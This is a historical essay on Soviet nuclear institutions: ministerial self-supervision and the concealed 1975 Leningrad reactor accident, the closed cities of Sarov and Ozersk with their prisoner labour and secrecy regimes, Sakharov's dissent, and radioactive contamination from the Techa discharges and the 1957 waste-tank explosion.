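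The state committee that supervised safety at nuclear power stations belonged to Minsredmash until 1984. The clearest account of how supervision worked is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency that includes the report of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg.

In 1975 three supervisory authorities approved the safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors. Two of them, responsible for mining safety and public health, were outside Minsredmash. All three accepted a design that broke safety rules already in force. The rules required the designers to list any violations, but they had listed none, so an inspector who relied on their paperwork had little chance of finding the problem.

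Critics of this arrangement argue that a ministry will hide its failures, and may stop learning from them, if it makes the product, employs the inspectors and decides who may see the evidence. A 1975 reactor accident at Leningrad is a good test of this argument, because the ministry designed the reactor, operated it and investigated the accident.

### The Leningrad accident

The reactor was an RBMK-1000, in which water flows past uranium fuel in separate tubes inside a large stack of graphite. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so if too much of it turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and make more steam. The reactor was also hard to control at low power, when operators could learn little from their instruments about conditions in the middle of the core.

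Leningrad's first unit, which started in 1973, was the model for the whole series. Its staff were still correcting the design as they ran it. Yusov and colleagues reconstruct the accident mainly from memoirs, especially those of Vitaly Abakumov, a reactor engineer on duty. Early on 30 November 1975 the shift had reduced the reactor to half power to take one of its two turbines out of service. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, the one still carrying a full load, and the automatic protection shut the reactor down.

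A reactor that has just stopped builds up xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons. The shift could wait a day or two for the xenon to decay, or restart at once by pulling out control rods, which also absorb neutrons. The deputy shift head ordered an immediate restart, and the operators broke the operating rules by withdrawing nearly all the manually controlled rods.

Most of the core stayed inactive, but a small region around channel 13-33 became active again. As the operators raised the power, nearly all of it came from this region. The fuel there overheated and the channel tube burst. When a moisture alarm went off, Mikhail Karrask, the engineer at the controls, pressed the emergency shutdown button.

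Workers later had to remove almost 100 damaged fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody warned the people who lived nearby. The accident rates as level 3 on the international scale of nuclear events, compared with level 7 for Chernobyl.

Abakumov blames Karrask for raising the power too fast and for adjusting sensors that would have held it down. He also blames the station's management for putting the electricity plan ahead of the rules, and says the shift feared losing its bonus. Karrask said the crew had saved the country from a disaster like Chernobyl and deserved awards instead of reprimands. Both men were defending their own conduct, but they describe a station where breaking the rules to get back on line was normal. Shteynberg's commission found the same preference for output across the industry.

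### What Chernobyl was not told

Minsredmash investigated the accident internally. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel tube. The ministry's experts evidently did not believe that the defect fully explained the accident, because by May 1976 a commission the ministry had set up after it was discussing how steam could accelerate the reaction. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but engineers installed one only after 1986.

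The Ministry of Power was then preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. According to Yusov and colleagues, Minsredmash kept the Ministry of Power's representatives out of the inquiry and would not let them read the findings. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl then at Leningrad, went to the control room the next day and asked to see the shift log. The director had forbidden staff to share it with anyone from the Ministry of Power. That same day, 1 December, the government approved the design of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors, the second of which exploded in 1986.

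The IAEA advisers confirm that the operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. Some of the remedies did reach them. After 1975 the designers changed the fuel, added control rods and automatic controls, and required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to stay in the core. But the operators received this rule without the most important reason for it, which was that an emergency shutdown with too few rods inserted could briefly increase the power instead of cutting it. Their manual treated the minimum as a way of keeping the power even across the core. On the night of the disaster the reactor was running below the minimum.

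Secrecy explains only part of this, however. Engineers discovered the fault in the shutdown rods in late 1983, during tests at the Ignalina station in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief designer then wrote to every station with an RBMK to say that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. Nobody imposed the limit, and the IAEA advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The Ministry of Power was much less secretive than Minsredmash, but it had also ignored odd signals from its reactors' protection systems.

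Secrecy deprived the Chernobyl operators of an explanation that might have made them more careful. The lack of an independent regulator probably mattered more, since even the people who knew most about the reactor's faults failed to correct them. No outside body had the knowledge and authority to keep the reactors shut until the faults were fixed. Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute later said that years of accident-free operation of military reactors had convinced the industry that good instructions guaranteed safety. Few people could question that belief while the ministry's accidents remained secret.

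The argument that evidence was hidden is strongest for the period after the explosion. In August 1986 Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were almost entirely to blame, and did not mention the faulty rods. Yet the designers had announced their main technical corrections within six weeks of the disaster. Investigators writing in Nuclear Engineering International recall that the managers of the reactor's design bureau and of the Kurchatov Institute refused to give them the data recorded at Chernobyl. The investigators eventually found it on radioactively contaminated papers, kept with the evidence from the criminal case in a separate room at the Supreme Court.

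### Why the bomb took only four years

Defenders of the system can point out that the Soviet Union, though devastated by the war, tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin's edict, and a transportable hydrogen bomb on 12 August 1953. Chernyshev, of the weapons laboratory in Sarov, attributes these results to the careful choice of priorities, the concentration of resources and the selection of talented staff. The laboratory has an obvious interest in that explanation. Guth, Luescher and Richers (2018) give a longer list of factors, including Soviet physics, captive German scientists, espionage, the arms industry and the Gulag.

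Espionage probably saved the most time on the design. In mid-October 1945, Beria received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and its components, based on information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, writes in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project that Kurchatov and the chief weapons designer, Yuli Khariton, based their first bomb on a report from Fuchs. So few people knew about the intelligence that even colleagues could mistake what Kurchatov had learned from it for his own insight. His deputy later wrote a biography that praised his scientific intuition, but documents published since then show that he had been reading about the American work.

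The hydrogen bomb is better evidence than the atomic bomb of what Soviet scientists and their organisation could do. Kramer reports that most observers in Russia and the West think spies were vital in speeding up the first atomic bomb but much less important for the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists were also well prepared to use what the spies sent. Nuclear physics was already a strong discipline in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

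A stolen design could not supply plutonium, and Beria's powers mattered most in producing it. The committee could take geologists, steel, electricity and factories from any other part of the economy without explaining why. It also had prisoners. Around 1950, the camps that served nuclear sites held about 100,000 people, some of them in special camps that were created for the project, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Forced labour made it easier to build quickly in remote forests, but it was not technically necessary, since the United States had built its own plants in about three years with paid workers.

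No one can say how long the project would have taken without Fuchs, or under Kapitsa's cheaper plan. Most likely, espionage shortened the design work and Beria's authority made it possible to build the mines and plants at the same time. This authority suited a single urgent task with a proven foreign model to copy and an obvious test of success. Managers of civilian power stations, however, needed to hear about small failures at other sites, and the programme's habits of secrecy discouraged people from sharing that information.

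### From Minsredmash to Rosatom

Lev Ryabev succeeded Slavsky in November 1986. In September 1989 the government renamed Minsredmash the Ministry of Atomic Power and Industry, though some sources date the change to 1986. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia created the Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom. It took over all the old ministry's functions, staff and assets inside Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)*, but soon lacked the money to support them.

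The new ministry inherited much of the old one's control over information. In the autumn of 1992 it had a Russian history journal withdraw an issue containing KGB documents on atomic espionage, saying that two of them might help other countries build a bomb. Copies reached researchers anyway. In 1995 the government appointed a group of 20, led by Ryabev and including six other officials from his ministry, to choose documents on the early programme for publication. Kramer expected little from it. The government had asked only for documents from 1954 or earlier, which excluded all of Slavsky's time as minister.

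In 2004 the Russian government replaced Minatom with a federal agency, and in 2007 it turned the agency into a state corporation, Rosatom, which runs both the nuclear weapons plants and the civilian power stations.

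## Arzamas-16: how a closed city worked

Rosatom's main weapons laboratory is still behind a fence in Sarov, about 400 km from Moscow. On 3 December 2026 an explosion at one of its production sites killed five people. Russia told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the explosion happened during an experiment with explosives, according to The Insider's *Russia tells IAEA that incident which killed five at nuclear center* (2026).

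In Soviet times, Sarov was called Arzamas-16 and was home to KB-11, the country's first laboratory for designing nuclear warheads. Historians can study how the closed city worked through Stalin's 1947 decree on guarding it and the memoirs of its best-known resident, the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

### A monastery in the forest

After the war, the physicists Kurchatov and Khariton and a general, Pavel Zernov, looked for a site. They chose a small town around an Orthodox monastery that had closed after the 1917 revolution. The government founded KB-11 there on 13 April 1946, with Zernov as director and Khariton as chief designer, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017).

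The town already had buildings and a munitions factory. Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, a study of forced labour in the nuclear programme, that the authorities had evicted the local population during the war to make way for the factory. The physicists set up their first laboratories in the monks' cells.

The first cover name was Arzamas-60, because the site was thought to be 60 km from Arzamas. Officials soon changed the number to 16, fearing that 60 would help someone find the place. The monastery was harder to hide, since pilgrims had known it for generations as the home of Saint Seraphim. The authorities classified its history, and decades later people born in the city knew almost nothing about it.

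### Fences within fences

Security began well outside the city, in a "special regime zone" around the perimeter where every resident needed a passport and a permit. Former convicts and other people the police considered undesirable could not live there. Outsiders could not stay overnight, hunt, or pick mushrooms and berries.

A double fence enclosed 232 square kilometres, an area roughly 15 km across. The town took up only part of this, and the rest was woodland and several isolated technical areas, which contained the laboratories, workshops and test sites. Each technical area had its own double or triple fence and armed patrols, so living in the town did not give residents access to the secret work.

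Stalin's 1947 decree assigned 1,400 guards to the site and ordered the security police to step up their work inside the city and in the districts around the outer zone. Bukharin adds that the government banned all flights over critical nuclear sites and put the sites on a priority list for air defence.

Fences could not stop a careless or disloyal employee from leaking secrets, so the authorities also restricted what people inside could learn. Scientists had to write their reports by hand, because the authorities did not trust typists, and use code words for sensitive terms, such as "zero point" for a neutron. Across the nuclear programme, uranium had code names such as lead, tar, phosphorus and bismuth, which differed from site to site and changed periodically. Gladyshev, the former chief engineer at Ozersk, thought that the security rules "bordered on insanity" and recalled that they often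 put workers in danger.

When Sakharov first visited Sarov in 1949, the physicist Yakov Zeldovich advised him not to learn secrets that did not concern him. Zeldovich said that Khariton had "taken on the burden of knowing it all". Someone had to know the whole design, because the designers could not make a warhead's parts fit together if everyone knew only their own.

The KGB had a special department for the nuclear programme, Department K, with branches in the regions. Its officers invented cover stories for the sites, checked how staff handled information and watched for foreign agents. They also relied on informers. Khariton later said that "Beria's people were everywhere".

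### Getting in

Since the city officially did not exist, it could not advertise for staff. Candidates first needed a recommendation from someone already in the programme, then the usual police checks and Party approval. The recommendation probably mattered, because the police who looked into a physicist's relatives and politics could not judge the physics.

On arrival, new residents were taught the security rules and signed a pledge of secrecy that covered much more than weapons. They could not tell outsiders about the city or the plant, explain how to get there, or name the nearby towns, rivers and lakes. Most of these facts were harmless separately, but a few together could have been enough to find the city on a map.

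The rules also reduced the chances of someone revealing a secret by accident. Residents could not make personal telephone calls outside the city, censors read all their letters, and officials encouraged new workers to limit how many outsiders they wrote to or met.

Leading physicists could find it hard to refuse an invitation. Sakharov turned down weapons work twice, in 1946 and 1947, preferring to stay in theoretical physics at the Lebedev Institute in Moscow. In June 1948 the authorities put him in a new hydrogen bomb group under his former supervisor, Igor Tamm. This time, he wrote, "nobody bothered to ask my consent". Early in 1949 Beria personally proposed that he move to KB-11, and he went in March 1950, according to Sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*. "The Installation" was the physicists' name for Sarov.

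Sakharov failed an obvious test of loyalty in the autumn of 1948, when a KGB general invited him to join the Communist Party and he refused. He told the general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people and the brutal campaign against better-off peasants. Such a remark could have ruined almost anyone else, but the bomb project needed him. Screening was therefore less strict for the most talented people, who also learned the most important secrets.

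### The prisoners and soldiers who built it

Prisoners worked at every major nuclear site, including Kurchatov's own laboratory in Moscow. Its staff club had once been a prison with machine-gun towers at the corners, as Kurchatov's deputy Igor Golovin told a newspaper in 1989. The 100,000 or so people in the nuclear camps around 1950 were less than 4 per cent of the Gulag's 2.7 million prisoners, but at some sites they made up a large town. Bukharin and Medvedev give similar figures:

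| Site | Date | Prisoners |
|---|---|---:|
| Sarov | Late 1947 | about 10,000 |
| Ozersk | Late 1947 | over 20,000 |
| Novouralsk | 1950–51 | over 18,000 |
| Zheleznogorsk | Early 1953 | over 27,000 |

The authorities tried to choose prisoners who would be safe around secrets, but they broke their own rules. At Ozersk, orders excluded political prisoners, former prisoners of war, serious criminals, Germans, Ukrainians and Balts. Yet Medvedev quotes a letter from I. P. Samokhvalov, who was arrested for "anti-Sovietism" as a schoolboy under 16 and was working at Ozersk by the end of 1946. The Moscow Times reports that many Soviet citizens returning from German captivity also went to the atomic project's special camps.

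Prisoners normally went home when they finished their sentences, and they might talk. The police therefore had a policy of sending prisoners to nuclear sites only if their sentences were at least five years and they had at least three years left to serve. When the building work was over, the prisoners went to the remote Arctic camps at Vorkuta for the rest of their terms. After that they had to live in the far north or Central Asia until 1955, when some could return to central Russia. Word spread through the Gulag that being sent to a nuclear site was as good as a death sentence.

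At Sarov this plan broke down in 1948, when the government amnestied prisoners with shorter sentences. On 30 August the camp freed 2,292 people, which suggests that the rule against short sentences was either new or widely ignored. The authorities expected most of them to stay on as civilian workers and would not let them leave. According to a local history that Medvedev cites, they worked badly, and many complained openly of being in prison again after serving their time.

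The history does not record what happened to them next, but Medvedev found a likely answer in a police order of 7 December 1948. It sent "all prisoners (2,000)" freed from the Sarov building project to a special camp in the Magadan region, on the Pacific side of Siberia. They had served their sentences or received an amnesty, but the state locked them up again because they knew where Sarov was.

The police made this a general practice in 1949. They shipped 5,665 people from the nuclear sites and other secret projects to Magadan before the sea froze that year, and by January 1952 there were 10,348 of them. Officially they were free workers on three-year contracts, but they lived under guard and could not leave their assigned places. Officials chose mines far from other settlements, some more than 1,000 km from Magadan, and kept people from different nuclear sites apart so that they could not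 combine what they knew. Samokhvalov was sent to a mine called "Longed-for One" in a gold-mining district, travelling across the country in a cattle wagon and then by steamer.

Soldiers, the other large group of builders, had somewhat better prospects. After their service they signed a 25-year secrecy pledge, and the security police had instructions to keep them on as civilians for other special projects. But many soldiers in the construction battalions had been prisoners of war in Germany, and the state distrusted them almost as much as convicts. One woman who had worked at Ozersk recalled that in August 1949 she, her soldier husband and their three-month-old son were put in a goods wagon and taken to the same mine as Samokhvalov. The soldiers learned of their demobilisation only in Magadan, where officials then forced them to sign on for three years.

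The authorities began releasing these exiles in 1954, after Stalin's death and Beria's arrest. The former exiles could still settle only in certain regions, never near a border. The KGB continued to watch them, and their pledge of secrecy was for life.

The state could not treat foreign scientists this way, since most of the Germans and Austrians in the programme would eventually go home. It kept them away from weapons work, concentrated them in police-run laboratories such as the one at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, and made them wait two years before repatriation so that their knowledge would go out of date.

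### Getting out

Salaried staff were also confined at first. They could leave Sarov on business, but otherwise only rarely, for sanatorium treatment or a family emergency. The head of security had to approve every trip, and his officers checked how long it lasted.

By 1954, directors of nuclear sites could, with the KGB's agreement, let selected workers leave for holidays, medical treatment or study. Travellers still needed approval for their route and had to sign another pledge. To discourage travel, the state paid a bonus of half a month's salary to anyone who spent a holiday inside the city. In 1957 all residents got passes that let them leave for a day whenever they wanted.

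The first concessions came soon after Stalin died, before the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles that could deter an attack. A less fearful political climate probably started the change, and the missiles made it easier to continue. Bukharin points out that the country had these missiles by 1957, so it had less to fear if someone revealed the location of a laboratory.

A day pass did not allow anyone to move away. Medvedev writes that employees of the most secret sites could not resign, while staff at less secret ones, such as the reactor institute at Obninsk, could. In the late 1950s, people who retired from the nuclear plants because of illness still had to sign the lifelong pledge.

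### Why the physicists stayed

Some of the first scientists at Sarov later said they had expected to leave after the first bomb exploded. They stayed for decades, partly because they had no right to resign, but also because many believed in the work. The war had ended less than a year before KB-11 opened, and physicists saw the American bomb as a threat. Sakharov had not fought, but he wrote that he felt like a soldier "in this scientific and technological war", a passage quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*.

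The scientists also lived well. Sakharov had an enormous salary and half a comfortable cottage. Leading scientists, unlike ordinary engineers, had homes in Moscow that they could visit. Lev Altshuler, another physicist at Sarov, recalled that their families lacked nothing.

Some scientists were safer in the city than in Moscow. From 1948 to 1953 Stalin's regime persecuted Jews and attacked whole fields of science. Several leading physicists at Sarov, including Khariton and Zeldovich, were Jewish, and Hargittai writes that the weapons project protected them. When Zeldovich got into trouble in Moscow, he found refuge in the closed city.

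Khariton, whose own father had died in a labour camp, could sometimes protect other people. He was one of the few who could telephone Beria and say that someone must not be exiled because the laboratory needed them, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. His influence depended entirely on his usefulness. Before the hydrogen bomb test, Beria sent two leading mathematicians to Sarov, apparently to replace Khariton and his deputy if the test failed.

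Khariton's position deprived him of privacy. Stalin ordered him to have a bodyguard at all times. He had studied at Cambridge in the 1920s, but afterwards he visited western Europe only once, on a short trip to Germany in 1945 to collect scientists and information. In 1964 he quietly asked a British visitor to Moscow for news of a Cambridge physicist, but evaded every attempt to learn his own identity.

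### How free were they?

The physicist Lev Landau joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence, and there was some truth in this. In June 1952 a philosopher attacked "Einsteinism" in the navy's newspaper, and physicists feared a purge like the one that had crushed Soviet genetics. Eleven of them wrote to Beria that December, defending relativity and quantum theory as the basis of atomic technology. Tamm and Sakharov signed the letter, and Kurchatov supported it.

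No purge took place. Sakharov.space credits the letter, but Stalin died less than three months later, and the campaign might have faded anyway. Still, the physicists had an argument that geneticists lacked, which was that they could not build Beria a hydrogen bomb if they were forbidden to use relativity.

Scientists at Sarov could also pursue ideas with no immediate military use. In 1950 Sakharov read a proposal by a young physicist, Oleg Lavrentyev, for a reactor that would produce energy by fusing light atoms, as a hydrogen bomb does, but slowly. Lavrentyev's design could not hold the extremely hot gas in place, so Sakharov suggested confining it with a magnetic field, and he and Tamm worked out the theory. This became the basis of the tokamak, still one of the main designs for a fusion reactor. The government funded the research in May 1951, but Sakharov's part of that year's theoretical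 work was not published until 1958.

Secrecy pledges did not stop trusted colleagues from talking about politics. Sakharov later said that reading and conversations with Tamm and others had introduced him to the ideas of an open society, world government and "convergence", the hope that capitalism and socialism would grow more alike. Tamm came from a school of physicists known for its moral as well as its professional standards, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*.

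This freedom did not extend to decisions about the weapons. On the evening after a successful hydrogen bomb test in November 1955, Sakharov proposed a toast that their devices should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military head of the test, replied with a dirty joke. Sakharov felt as if he had been "lashed by a whip". He took the joke to mean that scientists made the bombs and the leadership would decide where to aim them.

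### Sakharov's dissent

Isolation did not quickly turn Sakharov into a dissident. From 1950 to 1953 he saw prisoners pass his windows every morning, in "long gray lines" with guard dogs behind them. Yet when Stalin died, he wrote to his wife that he was thinking of the great man's humanity. He later explained that he had put so much of himself into the bomb that he needed "to create an illusory world" to justify it.

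Sakharov changed his mind because of the weapons' effects. The 1955 test killed a soldier and a young girl tens of kilometres from the explosion, and he began to study how fallout affected people much further away. He calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill up to 10,000 people over 5,000 years. In 1958 Khrushchev personally approved Sakharov's article on the subject because it suited Soviet propaganda against American testing. It appeared in magazines for foreign readers, but the Soviet public could not read it.

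Sakharov used his rank to object in private. In July 1961 he passed Khrushchev a note warning that new tests would damage disarmament talks. Khrushchev lectured him over dinner for half an hour or more, in front of the other guests: "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists." Sakharov returned to Sarov and finished the 50-megaton bomb whose test Slavsky watched that October. He had halved its planned power to reduce the fallout. Another private protest, against duplicate tests in 1962, also failed.

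From 1966 Sakharov spent more time in Moscow, where he combined weapons work with research at his old institute and joined other intellectuals in public appeals. In 1967 he wrote to Brezhnev to defend imprisoned dissidents. Slavsky called him a good scientist but a muddle-headed politician, and the ministry demoted him and cut his pay by nearly half, according to the introduction to Time's *Sakharov*, a set of extracts from his memoirs.

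Sakharov still had his clearance in 1968 when he openly wrote an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom. His secretary in the closed city typed it, as the Sakharov Foundation's *Fifty seven years ago* describes. Early that June, he was travelling to Sarov in Khariton's private railway carriage when Khariton told him that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted the essay withdrawn. Khariton read it overnight and called its contents awful. Sakharov answered that they reflected his beliefs and that it was too late to withdraw the essay.

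Another dissident, Andrei Amalrik, had given a copy to a Dutch journalist by mid-June, and *The New York Times* printed the full text on 22 July. According to *Time*, more than 18 million copies appeared around the world in 1968 and 1969. Slavsky would not let Sakharov return to Sarov.

The security rules were designed to stop people giving away technical information, and with Sakharov they succeeded. He kept his pledge and wrote very little about the weapons, even in his memoirs. But the rules were not meant to deal with an essay that contained no bomb designs, and the police could not keep him from forming opinions.

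His position may even have helped. He knew more than almost anyone about what nuclear war would do, he could approach the country's leaders directly, and for years he was too valuable to punish severely. But he turned to public protest only when he was spending more time away from Sarov, so isolation may have delayed him. His case is also hard to generalise from, because he was unusually privileged. Khariton, too, was horrified by a hydrogen bomb test and said such a weapon must never be used, but he ran the laboratory's scientific work until 1992.

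### A camp or an American town?

Siddiqi traces the closed cities' isolation and euphemisms back to the Gulag. He draws on camp instructions on passes and on censoring prisoners' letters, both of which predate the first nuclear city. He calls the result "atomized urbanism" because the state built real cities while trying to erase all evidence of them, and because they could not grow suburbs as ordinary cities do.

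The historian Kate Brown has emphasised an American model instead. Siddiqi cites an article of hers with "made in America" in its title, and her book *Plutopia* compares Ozersk with Richland, the town for workers at the American plutonium plant at Hanford. Early Ozersk kept its permanent staff apart from the soldiers and prisoners and appealed to the staff's sense of duty. By about 1960, according to a review of the book in Physics World, it had followed Richland in winning staff over with consumer comforts. The Wilson Center reports that Brown concludes residents were happy to give up rights in return for material security.

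People at Sarov themselves saw the resemblance to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and nicknamed their city "Los Arzamas." The nickname does not prove that anyone copied Los Alamos. Wartime Los Alamos also had fences, passes and censored mail, so the presence of all three at Sarov does not prove that the closed city grew out of the Gulag.

The treatment of the builders is better evidence for Siddiqi. The Soviet police could exile construction workers to keep the city's location secret because they already ran a network of remote camps and had long experience moving prisoners between them. The United States did not do this to the workers who built Los Alamos. Brown's comparison is more useful for the years after Stalin, when the exiles were coming home and the state needed skilled employees to stay in the closed cities willingly.

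## Chelyabinsk-40: privileges and concealed accidents

On 14 November 1945 Igor Kurchatov wrote to Beria asking to change the proposed site of the country's first plutonium plant. The plant was to be built in a remote area near the Ufa River, where it would have needed cooling towers. Kurchatov warned that the water in the towers would reach about 80°C and give off clouds of steam, especially in winter, which would reveal the plant. A large lake could absorb the heat without towers. The main objection was that a lake would give enemy pilots a landmark. Kurchatov replied, in a passage quoted by Bukharin, that this part of the Urals was full of lakes of much the same shape. His request succeeded, and the plant, later called Mayak, was built beside Lake Kyzyltash.

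Water used to cool the reactors went back into the lake, along with any radioactivity it had picked up. In the passage that Bukharin quotes, Kurchatov considered the lake only as a coolant and a landmark. The move also put the plant near the Techa, a slow river with dozens of villages along it. The American plutonium plant at Hanford stood on the Columbia, which Kate Brown describes in an interview, the Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), as a high-volume mountain river. Even there, the waste contaminated the fish and the people who ate them. The need to hide steam determined which river was at risk, though a plant on the Ufa might have been no better for the people downstream, and the decision to dump waste in the Techa came later.

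The plant's workers lived nearby in Chelyabinsk-40, now Ozersk.

### What the residents received

Stalin told Kurchatov that even a poor country could afford comfort for a small number of people, including country houses and private cars, according to *Plutopia*, the Wilson Center's report on a 2013 talk by Brown. For several years, very few people in Ozersk lived like that. An NKVD general had chosen a site where two footpaths crossed in the woods, and the prisoners who built the city first had to build their own construction camp and a road. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes a place with little basic infrastructure, poor housing and heavy drinking.

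Conditions improved after Stalin's death in 1953. Architects designed new apartments, shops and cinemas, and residents got a five-day working week and holiday resorts reserved for nuclear workers. Brown says wages were 30 per cent higher than those of other workers in the area. The schools had teachers with doctorates, so a plant worker's children could hope to rise in society. Most Soviet towns had poorly stocked shops, but those in Ozersk received supplies like those of the top leadership in Moscow. At one point residents owned two to twenty times as many cars and household appliances as the average Soviet citizen, depending on the item. Gourlay (2026), in *Phenomena*, adds that the city avoided the worst food shortages.

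Some closed cities outside the plutonium industry also combined isolation with comfort. "The privilege of seclusion", by the historian Ekaterina Emeliantseva, examines shopping and consumption in the closed northern city of Severodvinsk. Siddiqi recommends it as an introduction to the social history of closed cities in the late Soviet period.

The managers had practical reasons for this generosity. The soldiers, prisoners and single migrant labourers who had built the plant drank and fought, and nobody wanted them running reactors. Brown argues that managers at both Ozersk and Richland, the town that served Hanford, decided that married workers with children would be more reliable, and built cities that such families would be afraid to lose. According to the Wilson Center, residents could see from the neighbouring towns how much worse off they might become.

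In return, residents gave up their freedom of movement. Military officials ran Ozersk, which had no local Communist Party organisation of the usual kind, so residents also lacked even the limited part in local politics that other Soviet citizens had.

### Why they wanted to keep the fence

In government polls in 1989 and 1999, residents chose to keep the city closed. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened.

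By then the fence restricted outsiders more than residents, who had been able to leave for a day at will since 1957. It kept out crime, and presumably shoppers from less privileged towns. Konstantin, a former resident, recalled that in his childhood "city" had meant somewhere protected. He was shocked when he first saw a beggar, at the age of six, on a trip to another city. Another resident was proud that the state trusted people like him enough to let them live there. A third, Nikolai Rabotnov, said he had breathed the air of freedom inside the "barbed labyrinth".

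Brown describes the arrangement as an exchange in which residents gave up "their civil and biological rights for consumer rights", where biological rights means the right to live in a place free of poisons. This is persuasive for civil rights, since anyone in Ozersk could see the fence and the well-stocked shops. The loss of biological rights is harder to accept as an exchange, because residents did not know what they were giving up. Medical staff assured them that they were healthier and lived longer than the average citizen.

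The comparison was accurate but misleading. Ozersk's population was young and well fed and had its own doctors, so it would have looked healthy next to the rest of the country even if radiation was harming some of its workers. The doctors' figures also left out the tens of thousands of temporary workers who came to build new facilities or clean up spills. Nobody monitored their exposure, and any who fell ill later had already left the city.

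### Work without knowledge

Mikhail Gladyshev, whose memoir is one of the few accounts from the shop floor, ran the workshop that purified plutonium. His staff put plutonium paste in a box and handed it to the next plant without knowing how much plutonium it contained. He wrote that "it was not recommended for us to know". Even later, as chief engineer, he did not know the production plan.

If too much plutonium collects in one place, especially if it is dissolved in water, a chain reaction can start and give the people nearby a fatal burst of radiation. The safe amount depends on the container's shape and what else is in it, so someone has to track the quantities. Workers who did not know the quantities had to trust that someone more senior had done the calculations. Gladyshev wrote that they ran "double risks—losing health and losing freedom", because an accidental breach of secrecy could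 mean prison.

Production pressure added to the danger. Uranium fuel comes out of a reactor intensely radioactive, and operators were supposed to let it cool for 90 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. For many years the Ozersk plant processed fuel early, which released far more radioactive iodine. Workers could not judge whether the hurry was necessary because they did not know the production target.

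*Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015) reports that workers at the reactors and chemical plants received high doses in the early years and may also have inhaled plutonium. As a precaution, permanent staff wore badges that recorded their exposure, and managers moved those who had received too much to cleaner work. Soldiers and prisoners then did the dirty jobs. Brown describes them digging trenches in contaminated ground, repairing dangerously radioactive pipes and standing guard under yellow smog from the plant.

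Brown found only one person who raised the alarm in four decades, a KGB officer worried about people living downwind. Fear explains part of the silence, and Bukharin adds that many nuclear workers were sincerely patriotic. Early managers had described the plant as a front in a war, where some casualties were to be expected. The rules also made it unlikely that anyone would know there was a problem to report.

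### The Techa river

Reprocessing produced far more waste than plutonium. When the plant ran short of storage tanks, its managers discharged liquid waste into the Techa River. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, a study of women from the riverside villages, puts the total at 76 million cubic metres, containing 2.75 million curies of radioactivity. This radioactivity is nearly twice the highest estimate for the Leningrad reactor accident of 1975. About 95 per cent of it entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, according to the study.

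About 28,000 people lived along the river. They drank from it, washed in it and fished in it, and nobody told them about the waste. In August 1951 the authorities banned the use of river water in Metlino, the village 7 km from the outlet. The other villages got wells in 1953 and 1954, which was largely too late, because villagers took in about 95 per cent of their radioactive strontium between 1950 and 1953. The authorities evacuated Metlino in 1956, but not Muslyumovo, a village 78 km from the outlet.

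Doctors knew more about the villagers' illnesses than the villagers did. From the early 1950s, the doctors examined them every year, took blood and opened a file on each new baby. They found tiredness, aches and anaemia, and eventually named the condition chronic radiation syndrome. Brown thinks officials allowed this research because they were sure they could control the results. When people later suggested that contamination was making the villagers ill, officials blamed drink, inbreeding or "radiophobia", an irrational fear of radiation.

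The plant also poured waste into a small lake, Karachay. In 1967 the lake partly dried out, and the wind spread radioactive sediment over 1,800 square kilometres, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*.

### The explosion of 29 September 1957

The most dangerous waste stayed at the plant, in metal tanks inside concrete vaults. Each full tank held 70 to 80 tonnes, mostly nitrate salts in water. Radioactive decay heated the waste continuously, so the tanks needed a constant flow of cooling water. In September 1957 the temperature control on tank 14 failed and the tank received too little water. The liquid boiled away, and the dry salts heated to between 330 and 350°C and exploded at 4.20 pm on 29 September.

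The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but it released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. About 90 per cent fell within 5 km of the tank, mostly as coarse particles. The wind carried the other 2 million curies north-north-east, and within 11 hours they had settled over a long strip of forest and farmland. Strontium levels were at least twice the normal background across 23,000 square kilometres, where about 270,000 people lived in 217 settlements.

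Plant staff measured radiation along the strip that same night, but the evacuation took nearly two years:

| Time after the explosion | Villages | People moved |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 to 14 days | 3 | 1,100 |
| About 250 days | 7 | 2,280 |
| 330 to 670 days | 12 | 8,300 |

In the first three villages, officials washed the inhabitants, changed their clothes, demolished the houses and slaughtered the livestock. People in the later groups kept eating local food in the meantime. Inspectors started checking it that autumn, but the plant had the region's only laboratory able to measure radioactivity in food, and the government set no limits until May 1958. Over two years, the inspectors removed 2 to 3 per cent of the local supply.

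Secrecy undermined the protective measures. In early 1958 the government created a restricted zone of 700 square kilometres and put police around it. Villagers continued to use parts of it because they had too little clean pasture and no official explanation for the closure or the ban on hay.

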